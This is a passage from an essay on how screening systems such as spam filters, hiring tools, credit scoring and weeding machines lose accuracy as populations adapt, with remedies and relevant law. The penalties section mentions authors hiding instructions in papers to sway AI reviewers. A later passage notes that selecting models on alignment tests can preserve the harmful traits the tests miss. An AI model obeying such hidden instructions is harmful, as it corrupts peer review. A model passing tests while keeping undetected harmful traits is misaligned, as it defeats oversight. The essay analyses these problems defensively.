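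Independence among gatekeepers also protects people from being rejected repeatedly because of the same screening error. If five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and their errors are unrelated, a good applicant who tries all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance that every one rejects them. If all five use the same model with that error rate, the chance is 1 in 5.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms sharing a model can make worse hires overall, even when the model is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. Once one firm has hired the top-ranked candidate, a second firm using the same ranking hires the next one on the list. With a separate ranking, the second firm might have found someone the model had underrated.

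Buying models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Most of the language models that Xu and colleagues tested preferred machine-written résumé summaries to human ones, so five employers using five such models could still reward the same style. To check for independence, operators would need to compare the models' errors on the same cases. Each employer also has little reason to give up the most accurate model, because most of the benefit of variety goes to applicants and other employers.

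Different gatekeepers can also help with the measurement problem. If one lender rejects an applicant and another accepts, a shared credit record may show the first lender how the loan turned out. Lenders still learn nothing this way about people they all reject. Using different weeding methods helps control weeds for similar reasons, provided the other methods also remove weeds that look like the crop.

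### Penalties

An operator can also punish manipulation it detects. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 policy of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, treats hiding instructions in papers to influence AI reviewers as research misconduct.

Someone who weighs the odds will not cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the expected gain. Suppose hidden text raises the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points and the organizers catch 5% of offenders. The penalty must then be more than four times as bad as an acceptance is good. A ban lasting several years might be severe enough for a researcher, but it would mean little to a spammer who can register a new domain the same day.

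Hidden instructions are a good target for penalties because they are easy to define and have no honest purpose. It is much harder to define when an applicant has polished a CV too much. Penalties can also lead to false accusations. If a check wrongly flagged one in a thousand honest papers, a conference with 10,000 honest submissions would accuse about ten authors, so a person should review each case. Penalties also don't stop features from spreading through honest copying.

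### Which gatekeepers are most exposed

These remedies matter most when a population can change faster than the operator can update its gatekeeper. The delay usually comes from waiting for true outcomes and rarely from retraining, which took Hotmail an hour.

| Gatekeeper | Fastest response seen | Time until the operator can know the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Days | Minutes, once someone reads the message |
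| Web ranking | Between ranking updates | Clicks arrive at once, but they are a poor guide to quality |
| Phone-based scoring | Within a week of seeing the rule | Three months or more for a missed loan |
| Job screening | About a month after a new writing tool | Months or years of work |
| Camera-guided weeding | Two generations, in a greenhouse | One season, if someone inspects the spared plants |
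| Alignment tests | One generation of models, in theory | Possibly not until the model causes harm |

Job screening looks most vulnerable to losing accuracy, because writing tools spread quickly, outcomes arrive slowly, and employers see no outcomes for most applicants. An employer that judges recruits after a year could not have learned before April 2024 how well a cover letter written in April 2023 predicted performance, and by then applicants were using newer tools. Lenders face a shorter delay, but they can still lose a lot of money before the first missed payments reveal a new way of gaming the screening.

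Email filters face the fastest and most determined opponents. A provider that retrains its filter constantly can keep up with most of them, but a filter that nobody updates is very vulnerable to them. Web search operators can update quickly, but what they want is harder to observe. Björkegren and colleagues warned in the 2020 version of their paper that a social media platform might take years to learn that foreign actors had gamed its ranking.

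Weeds respond slowly to selection, so inspecting the spared plants every year should give a farmer time to react. Alignment tests raise a different concern, because selecting on a test can preserve the harmful traits it misses. It would help to also test each generation in ways that aren't used for selection.

A changing population poses little risk to some gatekeepers. For example, patients have no reason to imitate someone else's heart recording, and one patient's result doesn't affect the next patient's heart. Selective labels can still be a problem for a model that screens these recordings, and new equipment can make it inaccurate, but its decisions won't lead patients to evade it.

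An operator should also consider how recent its evidence is before it automates more decisions. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) treats both the amount and the recency of audit evidence as conditions for automating each type of action in fraud screening. By that standard, a large set of old outcomes is not enough to justify automation when the population changes within weeks.

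### What the law requires operators to measure

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring, but it doesn't explicitly require operators to measure how screening changes a population. It classes AI systems for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Their providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime, and the organizations that use them must monitor their operation. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs will shape its later inputs. That rule comes closest to addressing the feedback described here. Spam filters, ordinary web ranking and weeding machines are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

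The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A provider could probably comply using data on accepted applicants alone, because the Act does not require it to find out how rejected applicants would have done.

European data protection law also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. This limits how far an operator can rely on secrecy and makes the Kenyan results for disclosed rules more relevant than those for hidden ones.

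Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that employers using automated hiring tools must obtain a yearly bias audit, which compares pass rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. Repeated audits could reveal a shift in who passes, but not how many people had stopped applying or whether a high score still meant that an applicant could do the job.
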